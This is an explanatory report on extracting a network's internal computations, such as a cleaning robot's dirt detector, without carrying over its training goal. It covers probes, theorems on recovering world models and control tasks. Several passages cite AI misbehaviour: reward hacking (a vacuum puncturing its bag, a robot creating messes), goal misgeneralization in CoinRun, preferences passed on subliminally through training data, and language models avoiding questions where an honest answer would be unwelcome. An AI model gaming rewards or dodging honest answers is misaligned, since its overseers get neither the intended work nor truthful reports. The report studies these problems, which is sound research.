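# Can a neural network's internal computations be reused without its goals?

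## What it means to take a computation out without its goal

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned in training, called weights. It passes an input, such as a camera image, through a series of steps called layers to produce an output, such as a command to a motor. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives from the layer before, then passes on the results. A *representation* is the pattern of activity in an intermediate layer for a given input, written as a vector (an ordered list of numbers). Training changes the weights little by little to increase or reduce some quantity, called the *training objective*. For an image classifier this might be the number of wrong labels, while for a robot it is usually total reward, a score that engineers attach to what the robot does.

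Engineers choose a network's objective and training data, but not the steps it learns to compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that developers only have to design the training process and almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Some of those mechanisms compute things that would be useful for other purposes. For example, a network that steers a robot well through a room probably computes where the furniture is. The question is whether someone can extract such a computation and use it elsewhere as a plain *estimator*, a function that takes an input and returns an estimate of some fact about the world, without carrying over the objective it served.

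### A robot and an inspector

Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for each gram of dirt in its bag. Part of its network, the dirt detector, computes how much dirt is in view. A company that checks restaurant kitchens wants to use the dirt detector in a hygiene inspector, but has no use for the rest of the robot. The inspector is a program that uses photographs to give each room a cleanliness score and recommend what to do about it. Here the robot is the *source* and the inspector is the *host*.

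Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, explain the idea formally with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The whole network is a function *f* from camera image to motor command. A cut at an intermediate layer splits it into two functions, *f* = *f*₂ ∘ *f*₁, where *f*₁ turns the image into a representation and *f*₂ turns the representation into motion. If a simple function *g* maps the representation to a fact about the room, then *g* ∘ *f*₁ is an estimator of that fact, and it can run without *f*₂, the part that drives the robot.

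Taking a computation out without its goal is attractive because an agent (a system that chooses actions) may contain useful knowledge, but running the whole agent to get at it means letting it act. One proposal is to use AI as a microscope, studying what a network has learned about a subject instead of letting it decide anything. Another is to keep an agent's search for good plans and point it at a different target. Both depend on the agent's knowledge being separable from its goal.

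Some agents are designed with the goal separate from other computations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent with a learned transition model, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and action, and a separate learned reward model, which scores the states. Someone could remove the reward model and keep the transition model. Many other agents use a single network to go from image to action, and whatever it computes about dirt is mixed in the same weights with whatever makes it drive towards dirt. Even when the design has separate models, what each one learns may not be cleanly separated, as some transition models described below show.

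### Three things called a goal

People use "goal" for at least three things here, and they are easy to run together.

The training objective is a property of the training process, and one can read it in the code. It may not match what the designers wanted. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that might get a high reward by puncturing its bag and picking up the same dirt forever. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot, rewarded for cleaning up messes, that may get a high reward by making more messes to clean up.

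A *learned goal* is what a trained agent steers towards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The objective was "get the coin", but the learned goal was something like "go right", and nobody could have discovered this difference by inspecting the reward function. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even a single agent may not have one learned goal to leave behind. The critic, which estimates future reward, had learned a proxy based on location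 that the actor, which picks moves, did not share.

How closely the learned goal matches the training objective also depends on the kind of objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a mismatch can arise when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable score. If kitchens were always the dirtiest rooms in training, for example, the cleaning robot may have learned to head for kitchen tiles, and its "dirt detector" may partly be a tile detector.

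Language models add a third sense of "goal". Researchers call the pattern in a model's choices between options its *preferences*. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the task they chose. The models took the shorter version of a tedious job, such as alphabetical sorting, more often than the shorter version of a creative one. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Some of the patterns match what developers reward, such as a preference for questions that allow a very helpful answer. Others, such as the low ranking of real-estate work, have no obvious origin in training. That judgement is only suggestive, because Wang and colleagues did not vary the training objective and relied on the lack of a plausible explanation.

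The preferences a model shows in its choices need not work as goals either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven language models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of choices held back from the fit. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. A panel of language models that did not know which outcome was on offer favoured the text written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since texts they wrote when directly urged to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons.

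Evidence about one sense of "goal" may not apply to another. For example, finding that a language model's preference for certain animals passes into a host is weak evidence that an agent's drive towards coins would too. Likewise, a theorem about training objectives does not directly cover an agent that learned to move right. It helps to check which of the three senses each result concerns.

### Ways of taking something out

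Extraction can mean several procedures, and they differ mostly in how much of the source comes along.

The lightest method is to read off one quantity with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a frozen network's representation. For the dirt detector, one would collect the robot's representations of a few thousand photographs, have people label the dirt in each photograph, and fit a linear function from the representations to the labels. Li and colleagues recount a 2017 case in which a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews contained a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment as well as the best purpose-built methods. Setting that neuron's value made the network generate positive or negative text, which showed that the network used it. A probe alone can't show this because, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, it detects correlation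 and can succeed on a property that plays no part in the network's output. A probe may also compute the property itself instead of reading it from the representation, which researchers check for with control tasks.

*Stitching* moves whole layers. It joins the robot's lower layers to the inspector's upper layers through a small trained layer. The stitching penalty is how much worse the combined network performs than the intact inspector. The host receives the full representation, perhaps thousands of numbers, only some of which concern dirt.

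Researchers can also extract a *circuit*, a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one function. In the usual procedure, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a task, treat the network as a graph of components, intervene on components to find which ones matter for the task, and check how closely the remaining subgraph reproduces the full network's behaviour. However, people define the task, and a circuit that matches the network well on average over a dataset can match it badly on a given input.

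Distillation copies a network's behavior by training a student network on the outputs of a teacher, without transferring any weights. That doesn't clearly make it the safest way to leave a goal behind. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference can pass to a student through unrelated data, and that the two models need not share an architecture, size or pretraining corpus.

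Finally, people can work out what the computation does and write it again from scratch. Sharkey and colleagues cite researchers who replaced the parts of a curve detector in an image network with simple handcrafted ones. If the inspector's programmers can state the robot's rule as "count dark specks on pale floors", they can also see what the rule leaves out. People have managed to do this for only a few computations in large networks.

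### How the goal can come along

When the robot's dirt detector is reused in the inspector, the robot's objective could carry over in three ways. The literature has no shared names for them, so the terms *omission*, *slant* and *carried preference* are this report's own.

Omission means that the extracted part lacks information the source's objective did not need. The robot cannot climb, so it was never rewarded for dealing with dirt on top of a shelf, and its network may not register such dirt at all. If photographs of a filthy shelf and a clean one produce the same representation, every function of that representation gives the same answer for both, so an inspector that relies on it cannot tell them apart.

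There are decent theoretical reasons to expect an agent's model of its environment to omit some things. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited capacity should model what its planning needs and need not get the rest right. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents it as an advantage that models built this way can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. The agent's own behavior can also cause omissions. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 1979 result from control theory, which showed that when an agent keeps refitting its model to the data its own actions produce, the model in general ends up right only about the actions the agent settles on. A robot that stopped going under sofas early on may therefore have a badly wrong model of what lies under them.

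The test for omission is accuracy measured separately on the cases that the source's objective ignored. Suppose a test set has 1,000 patches of dirt, 950 on the floor and 50 on shelves, and the detector finds 940 of those on the floor and none on the shelves. A hygiene inspector who saw only the overall figure of 94% might think the detector works well, even though it misses all the dirt on shelves.

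Slant means that the extracted part's errors lean in a direction set by the source's objective or preferences. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a household robot that might get a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. A dirt detector taken from such a robot might overrate kitchen dirt because cleaning the kitchen earned the most reward. An inspector using the detector would then fail clean kitchens and pass dirty attics, even though the detector has information about both rooms.

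In one design, a formula gives the size of the lean. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train an agent's transition model and its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) on a single shared objective. The best model under that objective gives each possible course of events τ a probability *q*\*(τ) proportional to *p*(τ)*R*(τ), the true probability times the reward, so it does not match the true dynamics. If the robot faces a cupboard that holds 1 gram of dirt half the time and 3 grams the other half, and the reward equals the number of grams, the model's probability for 3 grams is (0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3), or 75%.

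Optimism helps the agent explore, and another term in the objective corrects for the exaggeration. Mete and colleagues added a gentler optimistic term to an existing agent, and its average score on a set of Atari games rose from 97% to 153% of the human level. An inspector that reused either transition model would expect too much dirt in cupboards. But in both cases the designers built the optimism into the model's own training objective, so we can't infer from either result how biased a model trained only to predict accurately would be.

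We can detect slant by comparing sources trained in the same world with different objectives. Suppose we train a second robot with the rewards reversed, 3 for the attic and 1 for the kitchen, and extract its detector in the same way. If the overrating moves from kitchens to attics, the objective caused it. If both detectors overrate kitchens, the more likely cause is the camera or the tiles. The two robots should learn from the same recorded images. Otherwise the robot rewarded more for kitchens will have seen more of them, and the comparison will mix the objective's effect on the network with its effect on the data.

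Carried preference means that the host's choices shift towards what the source preferred. For example, when the inspector is asked to recommend one of two cleaning schedules, it starts to favour the one that leaves rooms dirty, because dirt meant reward for the robot. If the detector outputs a single number, this seems possible only through errors in that number. But a full representation may also encode how much reward to expect from a scene, and the inspector's upper layers could come to rely on that during further training.

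The test compares the host's behaviour before and after it receives the computation. With language models, this can be as simple as asking for a favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses 50 open questions of this kind to measure whether a student has acquired a trait. For the inspector, both versions should get the same correct dirt figures before they choose a schedule. Otherwise, we could mistake a change in its estimates for a change in its preferences.

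Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) ran a real version of this test in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. They took language models that had acquired a trait from a teacher instructed to love cats, and used them to replace the text encoder of an image generator, the part that turns a prompt into a representation. They left the rest of the generator alone and counted cats in the images. The swap mostly carried over the topic of cats, and hardly any of the liking for them. The share of cat pictures rose by 16.5 percentage points on prompts such as "An animal I love", which is easy to misread as a carried preference, but it rose by 25.2 points on prompts about a hated animal. Models whose teacher *hated* cats also raised the share, by 7.8 and 15.1 points on the same two kinds of prompt.

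A before-and-after comparison therefore also needs a source with the opposite preference. For the inspector, that would be a detector from a robot that lost reward for every gram of dirt it met. If the inspector favours dirty rooms with either detector, the transplant has made dirt more prominent in its decisions, and the cleaning robot's reward did not cause the preference.

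## What can be proved about separating a world model from a goal

Several theorems concern when someone can recover an agent's knowledge of the world separately from its goal. They describe an agent by its policy, its *world model* and its goal, which may be a reward function or an instruction such as "reach the kitchen". The world model is whatever in the agent predicts how the environment will change, including in response to actions.

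People use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as any learned representation that captures at least some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. The theorems use a narrower definition. In most of them, a world model is a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each possible next state for every state and action.

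### Policy, goal and world model

Given any two of a goal, a world model and a policy, one can often work out the third. Planning starts from a goal and a world model and produces a policy. If the robot earns reward for dirt and the dirt is in the kitchen, it should drive to the kitchen. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a world model and produces a goal. Someone who knows where the dirt is and watches the robot drive there can guess that it is after dirt. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers the remaining case, which starts from a policy and a goal and produces a world model. If we know the robot is after dirt and see it head for the kitchen, we can infer that the kitchen is dirty, or at least that the robot's world model has dirt there.

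Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes economists as mostly trying to estimate people's preferences and the laws governing their environment from data, while reinforcement learning researchers mostly take both as given and compute a good policy. For someone who wants to reuse an agent's knowledge, the most important problem is recovering the agent's world model.

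### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that take their goal as an input. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random. A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a composite goal is met by completing any one of several sequences. The *depth* of a goal, written *n*, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

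The agent can be suboptimal as long as it satisfies a *regret bound*: for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible robot would complete a task 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, a robot that satisfies the bound must complete it at least 72% of the time.

The policy of any such agent determines an estimate of every transition probability *P* in its environment, with an error of at most

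√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the cleaning robot gets over a certain door sill on 70% of its attempts, and δ is 0.1. The bound is then 0.068 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0068 for goals of depth 10,001, so making the goals a hundred times deeper cuts the bound tenfold. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the robot gets stuck on the sill once in 100 attempts, the bound at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability of getting stuck. A robot that acts as if getting stuck were impossible would still satisfy the theorem, so a host that needs to know about rare accidents would have no guarantee of learning about them.

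The proof works by giving an algorithm for extracting the table. It offers the agent a choice between two bets and looks at which one it takes. To estimate the robot's chance of getting over the sill when it drives forward, one would do the following:

1. Choose a number of attempts *N*, say 10, and a second action, say turning left, that will only serve as a signal.
2. Choose a threshold *k*, starting low.
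3. Give the robot a goal with two alternatives. In one, it first drives forward, then makes ten attempts at the sill, of which at most *k* succeed. In the other, it first turns left, then makes ten attempts, of which more than *k* succeed.
4. Note the robot's first action, which reveals the alternative it has chosen.
5. Raise *k* by one and ask again, until the robot first chooses "at most *k*". Call that threshold *k*\*.
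6. Estimate the probability as (*k*\* − ½) / *N*.
7. Repeat for every other combination of state, action and next state.

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, counting the signal plus a return to the sill and an outcome for each attempt. If the true probability is 0.7, ten attempts produce six or fewer successes 35% of the time, and seven or fewer 62% of the time. A perfect robot will therefore bet on "more than 6" when *k* is 6, and switch to "at most 7" when *k* is 7. The estimate is 6.5/10, or 0.65. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8 out of ten, giving an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

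The method needs no labelled data or access to the network's weights, and the robot never has to carry out its plan, because the first action is enough. But it does need many questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. When *N* is 100, a binary search over *k* finds each one in about seven questions, for a total of about 14,000. The method would be impractical for a robot whose states are camera images, because there would be far too many transitions.

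Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced with goals of depth 600. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, each agent already had an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model the researchers knew was there, and is weaker evidence about networks without such a component.

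Asking about deeper goals did not make up for a poor model either. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the error stayed at 0.155 from depth 200 to depth 600. That makes sense if the algorithm recovers what the agent has learned, including its mistakes. If we assume only that an agent acts consistently with its own world model, the algorithm returns that model instead of the true one. The reward-weighted model described earlier put the chance of finding 3 grams of dirt at 75%, when the true chance was 50%. If an agent used that model to choose its bets, the algorithm would return 75%, so this kind of extraction doesn't remove slant.

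### What the theorem does not provide

The algorithm uses only the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't locate a part of the network that someone could remove. The network must contain the information, since it computes its policy from its activations, but the information could be spread through the same weights that choose the actions. Richens and colleagues note that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a forerunner of the theorem, about agents that adapt to changes in their environment, similarly leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. A company could use the algorithm to get a table of probabilities from a robot and still have no dirt detector to put in its hygiene inspector.

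The assumption that the goal is an input matters even more for reuse. Training built a single reward into the cleaning robot, so nobody can offer it bets about door sills. The theorem applies only to agents whose goal is already separate from the rest of the agent, at least where the instruction goes in.

Other researchers have relaxed some of the remaining assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, provided the latter fail less than half the time. The estimates from partly random agents are less precise. For deterministic agents, the paper also shows that far fewer goals are enough, since only goals with two alternatives are needed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires the agent to do well on average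 rather than on every goal.

That second change is useful because the original requirement is very strong. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that looks only at the current state and the goal can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of total failure once the goals are deep enough. So one can't extract an ever more accurate model from a single such agent by asking about ever deeper goals.

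They propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For the door sill, with δ at 0.1 and goals of depth 50, their bound on the error is 0.039, compared with 0.098 from the original theorem. But the certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so users must already know how often the agent gets over the sill before they can confirm that the agent knows it. They also prove that any model built from the agent's behaviour must have some error outside the certified transitions.

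Even a perfect table of transition probabilities leaves out some of what people mean by understanding an environment. If grease on the hob and smoke in the air always change together, the table can predict both after any action without showing whether one causes the other. Whether one does would matter to an inspector that has to decide what to clean, but Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in their class without knowing this.

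### Agents that look only one step ahead

The guarantee does not hold for agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any single transition probability.

Suppose the instruction is "be in the kitchen at the next step", and the robot drives forward instead of turning left. It would make the same choice whether driving forward worked 90% of the time and turning left 10%, or 51% and 49%, so the choice shows only which action is better. The proof uses the extreme case, environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, so the robot's choice doesn't reveal the probability of reaching the kitchen, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

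This also exposes a weakness in the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result that people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that a good controller's policy is deterministic, a condition that a controller taking the same action in every state would meet. A robot that always turns towards the dirtiest tile in view may clean very well without any extractable knowledge of how its actions change the room.

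### When nobody knows the goal

The algorithm above works because the person asking the questions also supplies the goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent's goal, if unknown, cannot be determined from its behaviour alone. This holds even if the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observations cannot help. The paper is about human preferences, but the argument applies to any policy.

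An agent can be split into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner describes how well or badly the agent pursues its reward, including its biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward function is part of some pair compatible with π, because one can choose a planner that returns π whatever the reward.

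Suppose a robot drives to the kitchen and vacuums the floor. The natural explanation is that it gets reward for clean floors and plans fairly well. Three *degenerate* pairs fit its behaviour exactly as well:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores the reward and always returns this policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
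- The reward is −1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The natural explanation also has a flipped version, in which the robot gets reward for dirty floors but plans so badly that it cleans them.

People usually deal with a surplus of explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Say the shortest program for the robot's policy has 1,000,000 characters. Applying a planner to a reward takes very little code, and the result has to be the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than 1,000,000 characters. The degenerate pairs are almost that short, since each consists of the policy and a few extra lines. The natural explanation also has to specify where the robot falls short of its goal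 and by how much, which probably makes it longer. A preference for simplicity would then favour the degenerate pairs. (Simplicity returns later in a different argument, about whether the smallest circuit that does a job has room for a goal of its own.)

They argue, but do not prove, that the natural explanation is longer. Their evidence is that people disagree about what counts as rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgements, so any particular account of an agent's biases must contain information that its behaviour does not. The result about the flipped pair doesn't depend on this claim. The flipped pair differs from the natural explanation by two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple, and no measure of this kind can distinguish a goal from its opposite. Program length depends on the programming language, but the result holds for any language in which operations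 like negation are short. This includes all ordinary languages, though someone could design one in which the right explanation is a single character long.

Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the goal is known and that the agent is at least minimally competent, meaning its regret is bounded. This rules out the flipped planner, because a robot that worked against every instruction would exceed the bound. In general, we have to assume something about the goal or the planner before we can infer the rest from behaviour.

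The problem is harder when the world model is also unknown. According to *Math for AI safety*, the same behaviour is then compatible with many pairings of a model with a goal, which makes slant hard to detect from outside. Suppose a robot's choices imply that a trip to the kitchen is worth 0.6 points. Its detector may put the chance of dirt there at 20% while its goal gives 3 points for finding dirt, or the detector may put the chance at 60% while the goal gives 1 point. The robot drives to the kitchen equally often in both cases, because both give 0.6. If the true chance is 20%, the first detector is accurate and safe to reuse, but the second overstates the chance of dirt threefold.

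The theorem limits what an observer can infer from behaviour, so it applies even to a robot with a cleanly separate detector and reward table. None of this therefore means that knowledge and goals are mixed inside the agent. The obvious next step is to examine the agent's internal computations.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which reading an agent's algorithm would help identify its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and think, based on his behaviour, that he probably will. She would call in either case. If we could read her algorithm, we would see either a step that estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, or one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour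 and calls when they are below 50%. We could then infer which outcome she wants, provided that variables with names like "win probability" mean what their names suggest.

A trained network has no variable names, so access to it gets around the impossibility result only as far as researchers can work out what its parts mean. This should be easier for knowledge than for goals. If a researcher finds a number in the robot that seems to be the chance of dirt in the kitchen, they can check its accuracy against how often a few hundred real kitchens are dirty. They have no equivalent set of facts for checking a preference.

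### Models that are correct for one goal only

Grimm introduced *value equivalence*, which makes precise the earlier point that an agent only needs to model what its planning requires.

Many agents plan by giving each state a value, which is the reward they can expect to collect from there on. They compute it with a *Bellman update*: the value of a state is the reward expected at the next step, plus the value of the state the agent expects to end up in. For a policy π and a function *v* that assigns values to states, the update is

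*T*π*v*(*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S*′) ],

where *A* is the action that π chooses in state *s*, *r* is the reward, *S*′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model of the environment enters through the expectation E, since it supplies the reward and the probabilities of the next states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets.

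For example, suppose that opening a certain cupboard can reveal no dirt (*x*), 5 grams (*y*) or 10 grams (*z*), worth 0, 5 and 10 to the cleaning robot. The cupboard always holds 5 grams, but the robot's model gives a 50% chance of no dirt, a 50% chance of 10 grams and no chance of 5 grams. The expected value is 5 either way, so the model leads the robot to the same decisions as an accurate model would.

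An inspector whose goal depends only on heavy soiling assigns the outcomes values of 0, 0 and 10. If it uses that model, the correct value is 0, but the model gives 5.

| Worth of *x*, *y*, *z* | Truth: always *y* | Robot's model: *x* or *z*, half each |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 (the robot's goal) | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0, 10, 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 10 | 10 |

This is an exact case of omission. The robot's goal never required it to distinguish a steady 5 grams from a gamble between 0 and 10, so nothing in training corrected the mistake. The model's estimate is too high for the second goal in the table and too low for the third, whereas slant would push the errors in one direction. The inspector can't repair the model by further calculation, because the robot's goal fixed only an average of 5, and that average is compatible with any probability of *z* from 0 to one half, provided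 *x* is equally likely. Under the inspector's goal, the correct value could be anything from 0 to 5.

Reuse is safe in the last row, where every outcome is worth twice as much and the robot's model is still right. More generally, Grimm proves that a model correct for some value functions is also correct for every weighted sum of them. Reuse is risky only if the new goal's values are not such a sum. If the robot had also trained on the goal that makes the outcomes worth 0, 0 and 10, only the true probabilities would have fitted both goals, and its model of the cupboard would be safe to reuse for any goal.

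The same reasoning shows how many goals are needed to determine a whole environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities contain 1,900 free numbers. If a model has to be correct for five policies and ten linearly independent value functions, at most 1,000 numbers remain free. With twenty such value functions, none remain free, and the model must be the true one. This fits the theorem about general agents. An agent that can handle many different goals has to get its environment right, while an agent with a single goal only has to get right what that goal depends on.

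In practice, an agent with one reward function needs even less. *Proper Value Equivalence* requires a model to be correct only about the value of each policy under that reward. Many inaccurate models meet this requirement for every possible policy, and planning with any of them still yields an optimal policy. If a feature of the environment, such as the background of an image, never affects the reward, the model can predict any changes to that feature. Perfect performance at the agent's own task is therefore no evidence that its world model is right about anything else.

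An engineer might try to avoid the problem by training the world model only to predict accurately, without using reward. This can reduce performance when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm proves that the most accurate model of a limited size may give wrong answers for the values that matter, even when another model of the same size would give all of them correctly. Designers who mainly want a capable agent therefore have a reason to train the model using reward, which makes it harder to reuse.

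*Proper Value Equivalence* shows that the training objective of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games, can be understood as pushing its model towards value equivalence. The theory shows only that such training permits a model to leave out parts of the true dynamics. A network with spare capacity might learn them anyway, so finding out what a particular model left out requires measurements like those made on MuZero, described below.

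## Whether a probe finds an estimate or computes it

Suppose the inspector's programmers train a probe on the robot's representations, and it classifies 95% of new photographs correctly. They may have found the robot's dirt detector, or they may have trained their own, which takes the robot's activity as input. In the second case, the robot's objective probably had little effect on the estimate, but there was also little to extract from the robot.

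### Training a probe

A linear probe multiplies the representation *h* by a matrix of weights *A* and adds a vector *b*, which gives one score per label. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*y* ~ softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

Training adjusts *A* and *b* to make the correct labels more probable, and researchers then measure accuracy on examples they held back.

A multilayer probe puts a layer of hidden units in between:

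*y* ~ softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*))

Here *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear probe can only add up evidence, so a dark speck counts the same on every floor. Hidden units let a probe count specks as dirt on a pale floor and as part of the pattern on a speckled one. They also make the probe much bigger. For a representation of 1,024 numbers and 45 possible labels, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights, and a probe with one layer of 1,000 hidden units has about 1.07 million.

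With enough hidden units, a multilayer probe can approximate practically any function of the representation *h*. If every input has a different representation, *h* determines the input and anything that can be worked out from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore warn in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the input.

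Language models seem to meet this condition. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely produce different representations in standard language models, both before and after training. They also found no two prompts with the same representation in billions of comparisons across six models. But *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that computing the input efficiently is still the hard part.

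The proof covers only text, so a robot's layers may still discard part of a camera image. Strong probes can test for this. If a large probe trained on thousands of labelled shelves can't tell filthy ones from clean ones, the robot's representation probably lacks the information. If the probe succeeds, it may have found the robot's own estimate or computed one itself.

### Random labels as a control

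Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. The control task used the same sentences and tags:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw a tag at random, with common tags drawn more often.
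2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. "Dog" might always count as a preposition.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on held-back sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Each word's tag is random, so the probe can predict it only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. It can score well above chance because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training data.

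| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Its score of 97.3% on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have reached a similar score largely by memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered the score on real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably help.

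Simple probes can have low selectivity too. In a second task, the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent. The control instead gave each word a fixed rule for its parent, which was either the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their vectors through a weight matrix, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7. Its extra 3.3 points on the real task could come from structure that ELMo encodes in a form the bilinear probe can't read, or from computation the probe does itself.

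Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words and recall their usual tags. An untrained network stacked on ELMo's word vectors supports this. A multilayer probe scored 97.1% on that network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so training seemed to add nothing when judged by accuracy alone, but selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer.

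For the dirt detector, kitchens could take the place of words. Say there are 200 kitchens with 20 photographs each. The programmers would give each kitchen a random dirt level, train the probe on 15 photographs of each kitchen and test it on the other 5. If the probe predicts the random levels well, it can recognise individual kitchens, so its success on the real labels may come from memorising which kitchens were dirty.

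### Objections to the controls

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, deny that there is any difference between finding an estimate and learning to compute it. They treat probing as a way to measure the mutual information between a representation *R* and a label *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. A probe's loss can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best measurement, and there is no reason to weaken it on purpose. A representation that preserves the sentence contains exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. On this view, we would learn about English from a perfect probe but nothing about the network.

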